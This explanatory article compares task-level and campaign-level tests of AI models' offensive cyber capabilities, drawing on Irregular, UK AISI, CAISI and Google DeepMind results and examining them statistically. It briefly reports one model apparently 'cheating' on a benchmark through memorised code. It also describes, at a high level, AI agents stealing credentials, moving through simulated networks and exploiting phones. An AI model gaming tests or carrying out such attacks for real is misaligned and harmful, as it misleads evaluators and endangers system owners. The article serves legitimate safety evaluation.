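# When task-level and campaign-level tests of dangerous AI capabilities disagree

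## What the two kinds of test measure

AI developers and government institutes test powerful models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems, helping someone make a biological weapon, or carrying out long projects without human supervision. The results inform decisions about who may use the model and under what safeguards. The two main methods are to give the model separate problems that each require one skill, or to place it in a simulation of a whole operation and see how far it gets.

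The same model can perform very differently on the two kinds of test. Irregular, a company that tests hacking ability for developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, ran both on GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI described in its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025). In one problem, the model diagnosed an encryption flaw in a custom communication protocol and wrote a program that recovered the protected text, according to Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex. Its average success rate across all the problems in vulnerability research and exploitation was 80%. Irregular also tested it in simulated networks, where it had to combine many such techniques to reach a target, and it completed none of them. Irregular attributed the failures mainly to unreliable sequencing and adaptation, since the model mostly had the individual techniques.

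### Three levels of test

The names for these kinds of test come from Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which describes a private collection of simulated attacks and distinguishes three levels. The levels are based on attack trees, diagrams that branch from an attacker's goal into the possible routes to it and record what each step requires.

A task-level test covers one skill in a self-contained setting. In cybersecurity, this is usually a capture-the-flag task (CTF), a security puzzle that the model solves by finding a hidden string. Princeton HAL's *Cybench* page describes a typical set of 40 professional-level puzzles from four hacking competitions. Such tests are easy to grade and repeat, and a failure usually points to a specific missing skill. However, they don't test whether the model can sequence its actions or adapt. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026),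 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, identifies two more weaknesses. Testers tell the model exactly what to look for, which a real attacker would have to work out, and the model may have seen published solutions during training. Familiarity with the code can also help. When Irregular asked the Chinese model GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source code, memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

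A path-level test covers several linked steps that make up one branch of an operation. It can show whether a model plans ahead and keeps track of what it has learned, but only over part of the attack. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) does not use Irregular's term, but its design is close to a path-level test. It separately scores breaking into a public-facing web application and spreading through an internal network from an entry point. The best system tested, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the internal-network tasks. Separate scores help to locate a weakness, but they cannot establish that the system would have reached the internal network on its own, because the testers supplied the entry point.

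A campaign-level test simulates a whole operation. The model must choose among several routes, link many steps and recover from errors. In cybersecurity, these tests usually take place on a cyber range, a simulated computer network where an attack can run from start to finish. Irregular bases its scenarios on real incidents. It extracts the decisions and constraints that the attackers faced, turns them into attack trees, and builds a new network around those trees. The networks include monitoring tools that react to the attacker and simulated employees who vary in how wary they are of deception. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models cannot learn them in advance.

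Success on a campaign-level test is direct evidence that a model can coordinate the steps of an operation, at least in the simulated setting. Irregular concedes that no simulation fully reproduces the defences and human behaviour of a live organisation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, noted in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that its ranges have lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts. Failure is harder to interpret than on a single puzzle, because a model that stalls halfway may lack the skill for the next step or may have lost track of a long plan. Campaigns also take a lot of work to build, so testers have few of them.

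Irregular wrote its levels for hacking, but they also apply to biology and to autonomy, meaning a model's ability to do long and complex work unsupervised. The examples below illustrate the idea.

| Level | Cybersecurity | Biology | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-level | Find the weakness in one encryption scheme | Spot the mistake in one written laboratory protocol | Fix one bug in a program |
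| Path-level | Move from one machine inside a network to a more important one | Plan one stage of a harmless experiment and troubleshoot it | Reproduce one published experiment, from code to analysis |
| Campaign-level | Take over a simulated company network, from first scan to final goal | Carry a harmless stand-in project from design to finished laboratory product | Run a research project for weeks, choosing experiments and recovering from failures |

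The line between task-level and campaign-level tests is not sharp. Irregular calls its task-level problems "Atomic Tasks", yet the hard ones require a model to chain several vulnerabilities together, as the company explains in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. They still count as task-level because each has a single objective in a bounded setting.

### How testers score them

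The standard measure for task-level tests is the pass rate. AISI, for example, gave models five attempts at each of 70 narrow cyber tasks and averaged the successes. Some testers instead count the tasks that a model solved at least once, which can give a very different result. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of 11 CyScenarioBench scenarios (64%) at least once, but that its average success rate across attempts was only 28%. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can easily retry, and the lower one is more relevant when a failed attempt would expose the attacker.

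A model can solve fewer challenges at least once and still have a higher average success rate. Irregular reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 of its medium and hard Atomic challenges at least once. Its later evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reported that GPT-6 Astra solved only 20 of 22 but had a higher average success rate than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three skill areas.

Campaigns need other measures, because a model may complete most of the steps and still fail. One is the step score, the average number of steps a model completes. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its comparison of open and closed models averaged the steps completed over ten runs. The average gives credit for partial progress but can hide very different behaviour. A model that always stops after step 16 has the same step score as one that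 completes all 32 steps in half its runs and none in the rest.

The completion rate is the share of attempts that reach the final goal. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 runs on AISI's hardest range, a completion rate of 100%. This measure is closest to what an attacker cares about, but it counts a run that fails at the last step the same as one that never got started. It is also imprecise when there are few runs. A model that succeeds one time in four on average would finish none of ten runs about 6% of the time.

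### What else goes into a score

Every score depends on both the model and its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's Codex scaffold but ran the model's predecessors in Irregular's own scaffold, so Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex compares combinations of model and scaffold.

Testers also limit a model's computing effort by setting a token budget, the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt, counted in word fragments called tokens. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI warned that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could change a judgement about risk. Choosing a good scaffold and a large enough budget is part of elicitation, which means getting a model's best possible performance on a test. If elicitation is poor,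 a low score may reflect the testers' set-up more than the model's limits.

A test can also become saturated, which means the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. In Irregular's review of the evidence, top scores on Cybench rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Anthropic's Mythos later completed every task in the set, according to the Frontier Model Forum, so a better model could not score higher.

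Developers use these results to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which their safety frameworks require stronger safeguards. The Forum found that most developers' cyber thresholds are variations on two ideas. A model reaches the threshold if it enables people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, or if it can carry out an entire attack without human help.

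### Uplift

A threshold about helping people depends on uplift, the difference that the model makes to their chance of success:

*Uplift = probability of success with the model − probability of success with the best other tools*

Suppose 30% of novices could complete a piece of work with search engines and existing software, and 45% could if they also had the model. The uplift is then 15 percentage points. There is no agreement on how many points should trigger safeguards. The Forum observes that developers set their thresholds at "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift and leave the amount to judgement.

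Neither task-level nor campaign-level tests measure this difference directly. Both normally record what a model does by itself, with no comparison group of people working without it. A model could pass 90% of a set of puzzles and provide little uplift, because its users could already get those answers elsewhere. It could also fail every campaign and still provide a lot of uplift, if it got users past the one step that had always stopped them. Irregular says that CyScenarioBench can help analyse uplift by tracking how much expertise an operator still needs and how much the model does unaided. Those are reasonable clues, but they don't measure what the operator could do without the model.

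Measuring both sides requires an uplift trial, which compares people working with a model to people working without it. Ideally, researchers assign participants to the two groups at random. Trials need human participants, so they are slower to run than automated tests, and most published comparisons between models use automated tests.

### Four forms of disagreement

Task-level and campaign-level results can conflict in several ways, and these do not all have the same consequences for a decision about safeguards.

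The clearest conflict is a reversed ranking, in which one model beats another on separate tasks but loses to it on whole operations. Irregular's results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol contain a weak example. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on network attack tasks (100% to 98%) and vulnerability research (92% to 91%), but GPT-5.6 Sol solved a long scenario that GPT-5.5 had not. Differences this small on 22 challenges could easily be chance, so a convincing reversal would need larger gaps or many more attempts.

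More often the ranking stays the same and the gap changes. GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol on both kinds of test in Irregular's evaluation, but by very different amounts:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack tasks | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation tasks | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion tasks (avoiding detection) | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench scenarios | 27% | 59% |

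Saturation explains part of this, because GPT-6 Astra had reached the maximum in two of the three task areas and those tasks could not show any further advantage. It does not explain the result for evasion, where scores could have gone well above 52% but the two models were still almost level. For evasion, the task-level result seems to be real evidence that little had changed, even though success on whole scenarios more than doubled.

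A disagreement matters most for policy when the results fall on opposite sides of a capability threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 86% on Irregular's network security tasks and 72% on its vulnerability research tasks, but completed none of its scenarios. OpenAI nonetheless treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity, a level in its Preparedness Framework that brings stronger safeguards. A model can meet the definition of "High" by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Irregular's scenario results are evidence against the first capability, while its task results are some evidence for the second. Irregular described "High" as a conservative posture that early-warning results may trigger. The two tests were compatible as measurements, but a decision-maker who relied on only one of them could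 have reached the opposite conclusion about safeguards.

Finally, the two kinds of test can show different rates of progress over time. Success on Irregular's hard Atomic Tasks was near zero until mid-2025 and reached roughly 60% by late autumn. At about that time, according to Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, no model the company had tested could solve any of its scenarios. GPT-5.4-Thinking later completed some, as Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* records, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on 9 of 10. The big jump therefore appears in 2025 in the task scores but in 2026 in the scenario scores. Irregular's evaluations have used between 10 and 13 scenarios, so the raw counts are not directly comparable. The averages seem steadier, at least for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 28% on the 11 scenarios of its own evaluation and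 27% in the later comparison with GPT-6 Astra.

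## Cyber tests that gave different answers about the same models

The UK AI Security Institute has tested many of the same models on both a large set of puzzles and simulated networks, so its results can show where the two kinds of test disagree. The disagreement that drew the most press attention involves Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but it is based on a handful of runs. There is better evidence for a less noticed disagreement involving two Chinese models.

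### AISI's tasks and ranges

AISI's narrow suite contains 96 self-contained tasks at four levels of difficulty, based on the experience a person would typically need: a technical background with little security knowledge, one to three years in cybersecurity (apprentice), three to ten years (practitioner), or more than ten (expert). For comparisons with older models, AISI uses 70 of these tasks, only eight of them at expert level. AISI built its advanced tasks with two security firms, Irregular and Crystal Peak Security, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. These tasks include working out how a program functions without its source code, exploiting memory flaws, attacking encryption and unpacking disguised malware.

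Each task also has an estimate of how long a human expert would need. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. The longest task takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, so the longest tasks can no longer distinguish the two models. Models can still improve on the expert-level tasks, where top scores are around 70%.

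The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines, divided into four sections. The model starts with a connection to the network but no credentials. It must find vulnerabilities, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and finally reach a protected database. AISI's March 2026 paper on the ranges estimated that a human would need 14 hours to complete all 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, gave an estimate of 20 hours, which later posts repeat.

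The second range, Cooling Tower, has 7 steps and simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both failed it at first, but got stuck on the ordinary IT steps that come before the industrial equipment. Their failures are therefore weak evidence of whether either model could attack industrial machinery.

Both ranges arrange their steps in a chain, so a model that gets stuck at step 11 isn't tested on step 12. If ten runs all stop at the same step, they mostly repeat the same measurement of whether the model can get past it.

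### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to a small group. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available in ChatGPT. The two models' results on AISI's tests were close:

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level tasks | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| The Last Ones, first comparison | 3 of 10 runs completed | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, later Mythos checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
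| Cooling Tower, later Mythos checkpoint | 3 of 10 | None |

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model, and AISI received the later one after its first report. At face value, the table shows that GPT-5.5 was better at separate tasks and Mythos was better at whole attacks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* summarised the first results that way, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) also reported the split.

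GPT-5.5's task-level lead over Mythos is tiny, and AISI considered it within the margin of error, The Decoder reported. The Decoder also gives expert-level averages of 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. All four models' percentages are consistent with a set of 21 expert tasks attempted five times each, or 105 attempts per model. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos 72 times. If every attempt were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 percentage points, roughly twice the gap.

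Fisher's exact test is the natural check for the range results because it suits small counts. Given the total number of completed runs, and assuming both models were equally likely to complete a run, it gives the probability, p, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. In the first comparison, the models completed five of twenty runs between them. The split was 3 to 2, the most even possible, so p = 1.0 and the result is no evidence of a difference between the models.

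The later checkpoint's lead of 6 to 3 is larger, but p is still about 0.37. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large in more than a third of such comparisons. Against a model with three completions in ten attempts, another model would need nine to bring p below the conventional 0.05. GPT-5.5's count is also somewhat uncertain, because press reports of the first comparison gave 2 completions and AISI's later post gives 3 without explaining the change. Using 2 lowers p to about 0.17. On Cooling Tower, 3 completions against none would give a p of about 0.21 if GPT-5.5 also had ten attempts.

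These results don't show that the models are equal, because with so few runs they would look much the same even if Mythos were twice as likely to finish the range. The step scores don't distinguish the models either, since both averaged about 22 steps in the first comparison.

AISI's earlier figure for Mythos further weakens the case for a reversal. In April, AISI reported that Mythos succeeded on 73% of expert-level attempts, averaged over five runs with up to 50 million tokens each. Neither that post nor The Decoder's account of the later comparison explains why the figure became 68.6%. A fresh set of runs could have produced the drop by chance, since in 105 attempts 73% would be 77 successes and 68.6% would be 72. AISI may also have changed the tasks, since The Decoder counted 95 in the suite and AISI later counted 96. Mythos's own score changed by more than the gap between the two models'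 scores. With the April figure, Mythos would lead on both kinds of test, so there would be no reversal.

Other task-level evidence also favours Mythos. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into a single index. In its *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 on that index, and GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. GPT-5.5's narrow lead on one set of expert tasks does not seem to extend to exploit writing in general.

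The tests disagree in a different way when Mythos is compared with older models. *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?*, in the trade publication UC Today, noted that Mythos scored above 85% on apprentice-level tasks, about the same as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. On The Last Ones, Mythos averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, and was the first model to finish. The gap looks small on tasks and large on campaigns mostly because these tasks were easy. Harder tasks could detect the improvement too, since Mythos scored 68.6% on expert tasks and GPT-5.4 scored 52.4%, a difference that would have a p-value of about 0.02 if we again assume 105 independent attempts.

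### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

AISI's comparison of open-weight and closed models contains a more convincing case. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot withdraw it after release. AISI wanted to know how many months such models trail the best closed ones, because that is roughly how long defenders have to prepare before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. The two kinds of test gave different answers:

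| Open-weight model | Match on narrow tasks | Match on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks at all four levels of difficulty, but fell behind it on the cyber range. In the range's network, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled, while Opus 4.6 went on to average 16 steps.

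DeepSeek V4-Pro and Sonnet 4.5 probably rank in opposite orders on the narrow tasks and The Last Ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks, and Sonnet 4.5 probably scored below both, since AISI describes it as below the cyber frontier. But Sonnet 4.5 got further than DeepSeek V4-Pro on The Last Ones.

These differences are harder to test than completion counts, because a significance test on step scores needs the results of individual runs, and AISI's text gives only averages and comparisons. A difference of five steps is substantial if most of GLM-5.2's runs stopped near step 11 and most of Opus 4.6's went well past it, but it means much less if both models' runs varied widely. Two observations support the finding: AISI saw the same pattern in two models from different developers, and it says the results were broadly consistent on its other ranges.

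AISI nevertheless treats the range comparison as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks, because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. More runs on the same ranges would not fix this. If GLM-5.2 is bad at the technique needed to get past step 11, it could stall there in a hundred runs and still do well on a network that doesn't require that technique.

Those grounds don't justify discarding the result, though, because it affects the estimate AISI set out to make. Defenders have 4 or 5 months before an open-weight model catches up based on the narrow tasks, or about 7 months based on the range.

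### Kimi K3

In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The assessment, published by CAISI (2026), includes a task-level test, ExploitBench, and a campaign-level test, The Last Ones. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The model earns credit for each milestone toward a working exploit, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses.

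| Model | ExploitBench score | Average step on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 17 |
| Leading US models | 76% | 28.5 |

*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the average for the leading US models on ExploitBench. The models rank in the same order on both tests, but the gaps between them are hard to compare because a percentage point on one test doesn't correspond to a fixed number of steps on the other. Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench is also uncertain, because 8 points is a small difference on 41 tasks.

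The tests disagree when each is treated as a yes-or-no question about capability. Kimi K3 never reached the final ExploitBench milestone, which is running code of its choice, in 41 attempts. The leading US models reached it in 20 of 41 on average. Yet Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of its ten runs. A decision-maker whose threshold was a full exploit against V8 would place the model below it, while one whose threshold was an unaided attack on a weakly defended network could place the model above it. Irregular found the opposite pattern for GPT-5.3-Codex, which did well on tasks but completed no scenarios.

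One completed run shows that Kimi K3 can finish the range, although its true completion rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The test results therefore conflict despite the small sample. The conflict probably comes more from the targets than from the difference between tasks and campaigns. V8 is part of a widely used browser, whereas The Last Ones has no active defenders and contains a planted route to the goal.

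### AgentCyberRange and CAIBench

Two benchmarks from outside government allow further comparisons of rankings, though neither sets puzzles against full campaigns as clearly as AISI does. In AgentCyberRange, both parts are closer to path-level tests. Liu and colleagues ran six systems three times on each part and reported both a single-attempt score and the average of three attempts:

| Model | Web, single attempt | Web, average | Internal network, single attempt | Internal network, average |
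|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 19.1% | 16.1% | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.4% | 14.5% | 12.2% | 15.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 10.9% | 12.4% | 19.5% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.8% | 8.2% | 17.1% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 10.0% | 8.2% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 3.6% | 3.0% | 12.2% | 5.7% |

In the single attempts, Opus 4.7 ranks second on the web tasks but falls behind Qwen-3.7-Max and GLM-5.1 on the internal networks. This apparent reversal disappears in the averages, where the models rank in the same order on both parts, except that GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4-Pro tie on the web tasks. The percentages imply that the internal networks had 41 scored machines, so the apparent reversal between Opus 4.7 and Qwen-3.7-Max reflected a difference of three machines in one attempt.

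GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 still grew from less than 2 points on the web tasks to almost 17 on the internal networks. The difference is large, but the machines sit in only eight networks, and failing to take over one machine can block access to those behind it. Opus 4.7 also refused to continue in 12 trials, which Liu and colleagues excluded. The finding is suggestive, but confirming it would require testing on more networks.

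AgentCyberRange gives only mixed support to AISI's finding about open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored about half as much as GPT-5.5 on the web tasks but less than 40% as much on the internal networks. However, it came closer to Opus 4.7 on the internal networks than on the web tasks.

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, from the security company Alias Robotics, appears to show a clearer reversal. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on separate puzzles and on ten cyber ranges. Sonnet 4.5 led by 46% to 28% on puzzles from Cybench and by 75% to 58% on an easier set, but GPT-5 led by 60% to 50% on the ranges.

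GPT-5's lead on the ranges is one range out of ten (Fisher's test, p = 1.0). Sonnet 4.5's 18-point lead on Cybench is not statistically significant either, with p at about 0.2 for 35 puzzles and about 0.1 when the easier set is added. Sonnet 4.5 may well have been better at puzzles, but there is no evidence that GPT-5 was better on the ranges. Some of the ranges are also fairly short. One requires reusing a password, logging in remotely and gaining administrator rights. The company also used a different agent set-up for the ranges than for the puzzles, which makes the results harder to compare.

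### Which disagreements survive

AISI's open-weight results are also relevant to the fourth form of disagreement, different rates of progress. In 2025 tests, AISI found that open-weight models trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months. The newer lag of 4 to 5 months on narrow tasks suggests that they are catching up, but the lag of about 7 months on The Last Ones is within the 2025 estimate and shows no clear narrowing. AISI does not give a separate 2025 figure for its cyber ranges, so it is uncertain whether progress on them was slower.

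| Comparison | Form of disagreement | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, AISI | Reversed ranking | No. Neither lead is established |
| Mythos Preview and older models, AISI | Changed gap | Mostly no. Harder tasks also show a large gap |
| GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6, AISI | Changed gap | Probably, but on few ranges |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro and Sonnet 4.5, AISI | Reversed ranking, by inference | Probably, but on few ranges |
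| Open-weight lag in 2025 and 2026, AISI | Different rates of progress | Unclear |
| Kimi K3, AISI and CAISI | Opposite sides of a possible threshold | Yes, but the targets differ greatly in difficulty |
| Opus 4.7 and Qwen-3.7-Max, AgentCyberRange | Reversed ranking | No. It disappears in the averages |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, AgentCyberRange | Changed gap | Possibly |
| Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, CAIBench | Reversed ranking | No. The range lead is one range |

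More runs could settle some of these cases fairly cheaply. If Mythos's true completion rate on The Last Ones were 60% and GPT-5.5's were 30%, about 50 runs of each would have a good chance of showing the difference. AISI put the cost of a full run with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, so 50 runs would cost about $4,250, although newer models may cost more. Extra runs would help much less with the GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro results, because those models need to be tested on more networks. AISI has since built several harder ranges, including the one in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Testing open-weight models on those ranges would show whether they fall behind on long attacks in general or only on particular networks.

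## Three views on which result to trust

When a model's task scores and campaign scores disagree, some researchers give more weight to the tasks and others to the campaigns. A third group doubts that either can establish how dangerous a model is without evidence of what people do with it. These views differ mostly in emphasis. AISI and Irregular each run both kinds of test, and AISI has cautioned that no single benchmark result is a precise measure of capability, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

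### The case for task-level results

When AISI's narrow tasks and its cyber range implied different lags for open-weight models, AISI gave more weight to the narrow tasks, partly because it has few ranges. It also cited the difficulty of telling whether a model that stalls on a range lacks the skill for the next step or can't sustain a long plan.

AISI gave each model 350 attempts at narrow tasks (70 tasks, five attempts each) but only ten runs on The Last Ones. For a model that succeeds half the time, the standard error is about 16 percentage points with ten independent attempts and under 3 points with 350. Repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome, so the true standard error for the narrow tasks is higher. But it would be only about 6 points even if all five attempts at each task always had the same outcome.

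Tasks also make better use of computing power because they produce more graded results per token. AISI capped each task attempt at 2.5 million tokens and each range run at 100 million, so the 350 task attempts could use at most 875 million tokens and the ten range runs at most 1 billion.

Human baselines are also easier to obtain for tasks, because an expert can work through a puzzle against the clock. For The Last Ones, AISI has published only estimates of human times. Human times give different puzzles a common unit, so researchers can plot progress over several years. Ranges have no such unit, because step 12 on one network may be much harder than step 12 on another. AISI concedes that human times are inexact predictors, since models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly and have little trouble with others that people find hard. It uses them anyway because they give it a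 measure of autonomy that it can use to identify trends.

Irregular accepts part of this case, although it is the main advocate of scenario tests. Its *FrontierCyber*, which introduces a benchmark built on real phones, databases and other systems, calls controlled benchmarks essential because they are repeatable and objectively assessed. It also warns about saturation. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index warned that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

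### Google DeepMind's bottleneck method

Another objection to task-level tests is that they cover whichever skills are easy to turn into puzzles, which may not be the ones that hold attackers back. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried to solve this with a four-step method that starts from whole attacks and works back to the tasks. They argue that sophisticated attacks have been rare because a few of their stages take a lot of resources, and that the main danger from AI is that it could greatly reduce the resources needed. They therefore think testers should concentrate on those stages.

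The first is to choose a representative set of attacks, which Rodriguez and colleagues compare to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. They analysed over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past incidents, and selected seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks on previously unknown software flaws. They favoured types that are common, do serious damage and could benefit from AI.

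The second is to find the bottlenecks. Rodriguez and colleagues drew up candidates from a database of past intrusions, then checked them by surveying ten offensive security experts at Google about 13 major attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. The experts estimated how many days a colleague of median skill would need to repeat each phase of an attack without AI, and what the equipment and infrastructure would cost. Each expert assessed two attacks, so seven attacks received two estimates and six received one. A second expert commented on each single estimate. The researchers converted working days into dollars using a salary of $500,000, and defined a bottleneck as any phase that made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

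| Phase of the attack | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing the malware or exploit) | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

The shares add up to about 100%, so they appear to be averages over all the attacks, including those where a phase was not a bottleneck.

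In the third stage, testers build or find tests for the bottlenecks. Ideally, the tests measure how much time the model saves, how reliably it succeeds, how much expertise the user still needs, and whether the model can repeat the work against many targets. In the fourth stage, they run the model and combine the savings across all the attack types into a "cost differential score".

This could be more useful than an average pass rate because the stages of an attack account for different shares of its cost. A model that made weaponization 90% cheaper would cut the cost of an average attack by about 32%, while one that made installation 90% cheaper would cut it by about 3%. Two models with the same average score on a set of puzzles could therefore differ greatly in their value to an attacker.

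Rodriguez and colleagues tried the method on an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, using 50 private challenges from Pattern Labs (now Irregular). The model solved 11, including 40% of those in operational security (avoiding detection and attribution), 30% in malware development, 11% in reconnaissance and 6% in exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers linked its strength in operational security mainly to installation and to command and control, which the experts had rated as the two cheapest phases. They concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, but they allowed it only 30 commands per challenge. They also reported solve rates rather than measured savings in time or money, so the cost score was still mostly a proposal.

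The list of bottlenecks is based on the judgement of ten people at one company about 13 attacks, and a single case can change it a lot. Without SolarWinds, the average share for actions on objectives drops from 17.6% to 11%. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, still lists bottleneck analysis as foundational work to be done. It also notes that knowledge of past operations is scattered across reports that describe them inconsistently.

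A deeper problem is that the seven phases do not include coordination. The method counts a saving in one phase even if the model could not carry its results into the next. That is reasonable when a skilled person directs the attack and uses the model for the expensive parts, but not when the model works alone. Gemini often made syntax errors in multi-step tasks or got stuck in loops of trying small variations. Errors like these can build up over a long operation.

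### The case for campaign-level results

Irregular argues that harms such as a stolen database or a disabled power station result from a whole operation, so an attacker who can do every step but can't connect them can't cause such harm. When Irregular introduced CyScenarioBench in December 2025, it gave examples of abilities that only appear over many steps. To move through a network, an attacker has to keep track of which credentials open which machines, decide when to dig deeper and when to move on, and avoid setting off alarms. To deceive an employee over several conversations, an attacker has to keep a false identity consistent and adapt as the employee becomes suspicious.

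Choosing what to attack is another such skill. In one FrontierCyber challenge, Irregular gave models control of an ordinary app on a physical phone and asked them to extract a file that the app had no permission to read. The models surveyed the phone's components, picked out the few that might provide access, and searched their code for a flaw. In another challenge, the only way in was an incoming text message, and one model tried to use the message to trigger the phone's voice assistant. AISI's Mahmoud Ghanem similarly said in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that long ranges can show whether a model backtracks, or finds a new kind of vulnerability in one part of a network and uses it in another.

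Liu and colleagues give the most concrete example of what an isolated test would miss. In one of their networks, the agent had to take over a company wiki, search it for passwords, use those to log in to the company's code store, and find a flaw in another application's code there. Agents took over the wiki, which would have counted as a success in a test of that step alone, but they failed to search it systematically and so never found the rest of the route.

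Their experiments with hints show roughly how much this matters. GPT-5.5 solved 16.1% of the web tasks when given only the application's address, and 33.0% when also told which pages were vulnerable and to what type of attack. Its score on the internal networks rose from 31.7% to 46.3% when it was given the network layout and details of the weaknesses. On the web tasks, the model could find on its own only about half of what it could exploit with hints, and many task-level tests include such hints.

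In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) also call for benchmarks that cover the full life cycle of an attack. They note that existing ones leave out critical steps such as chaining exploits together.

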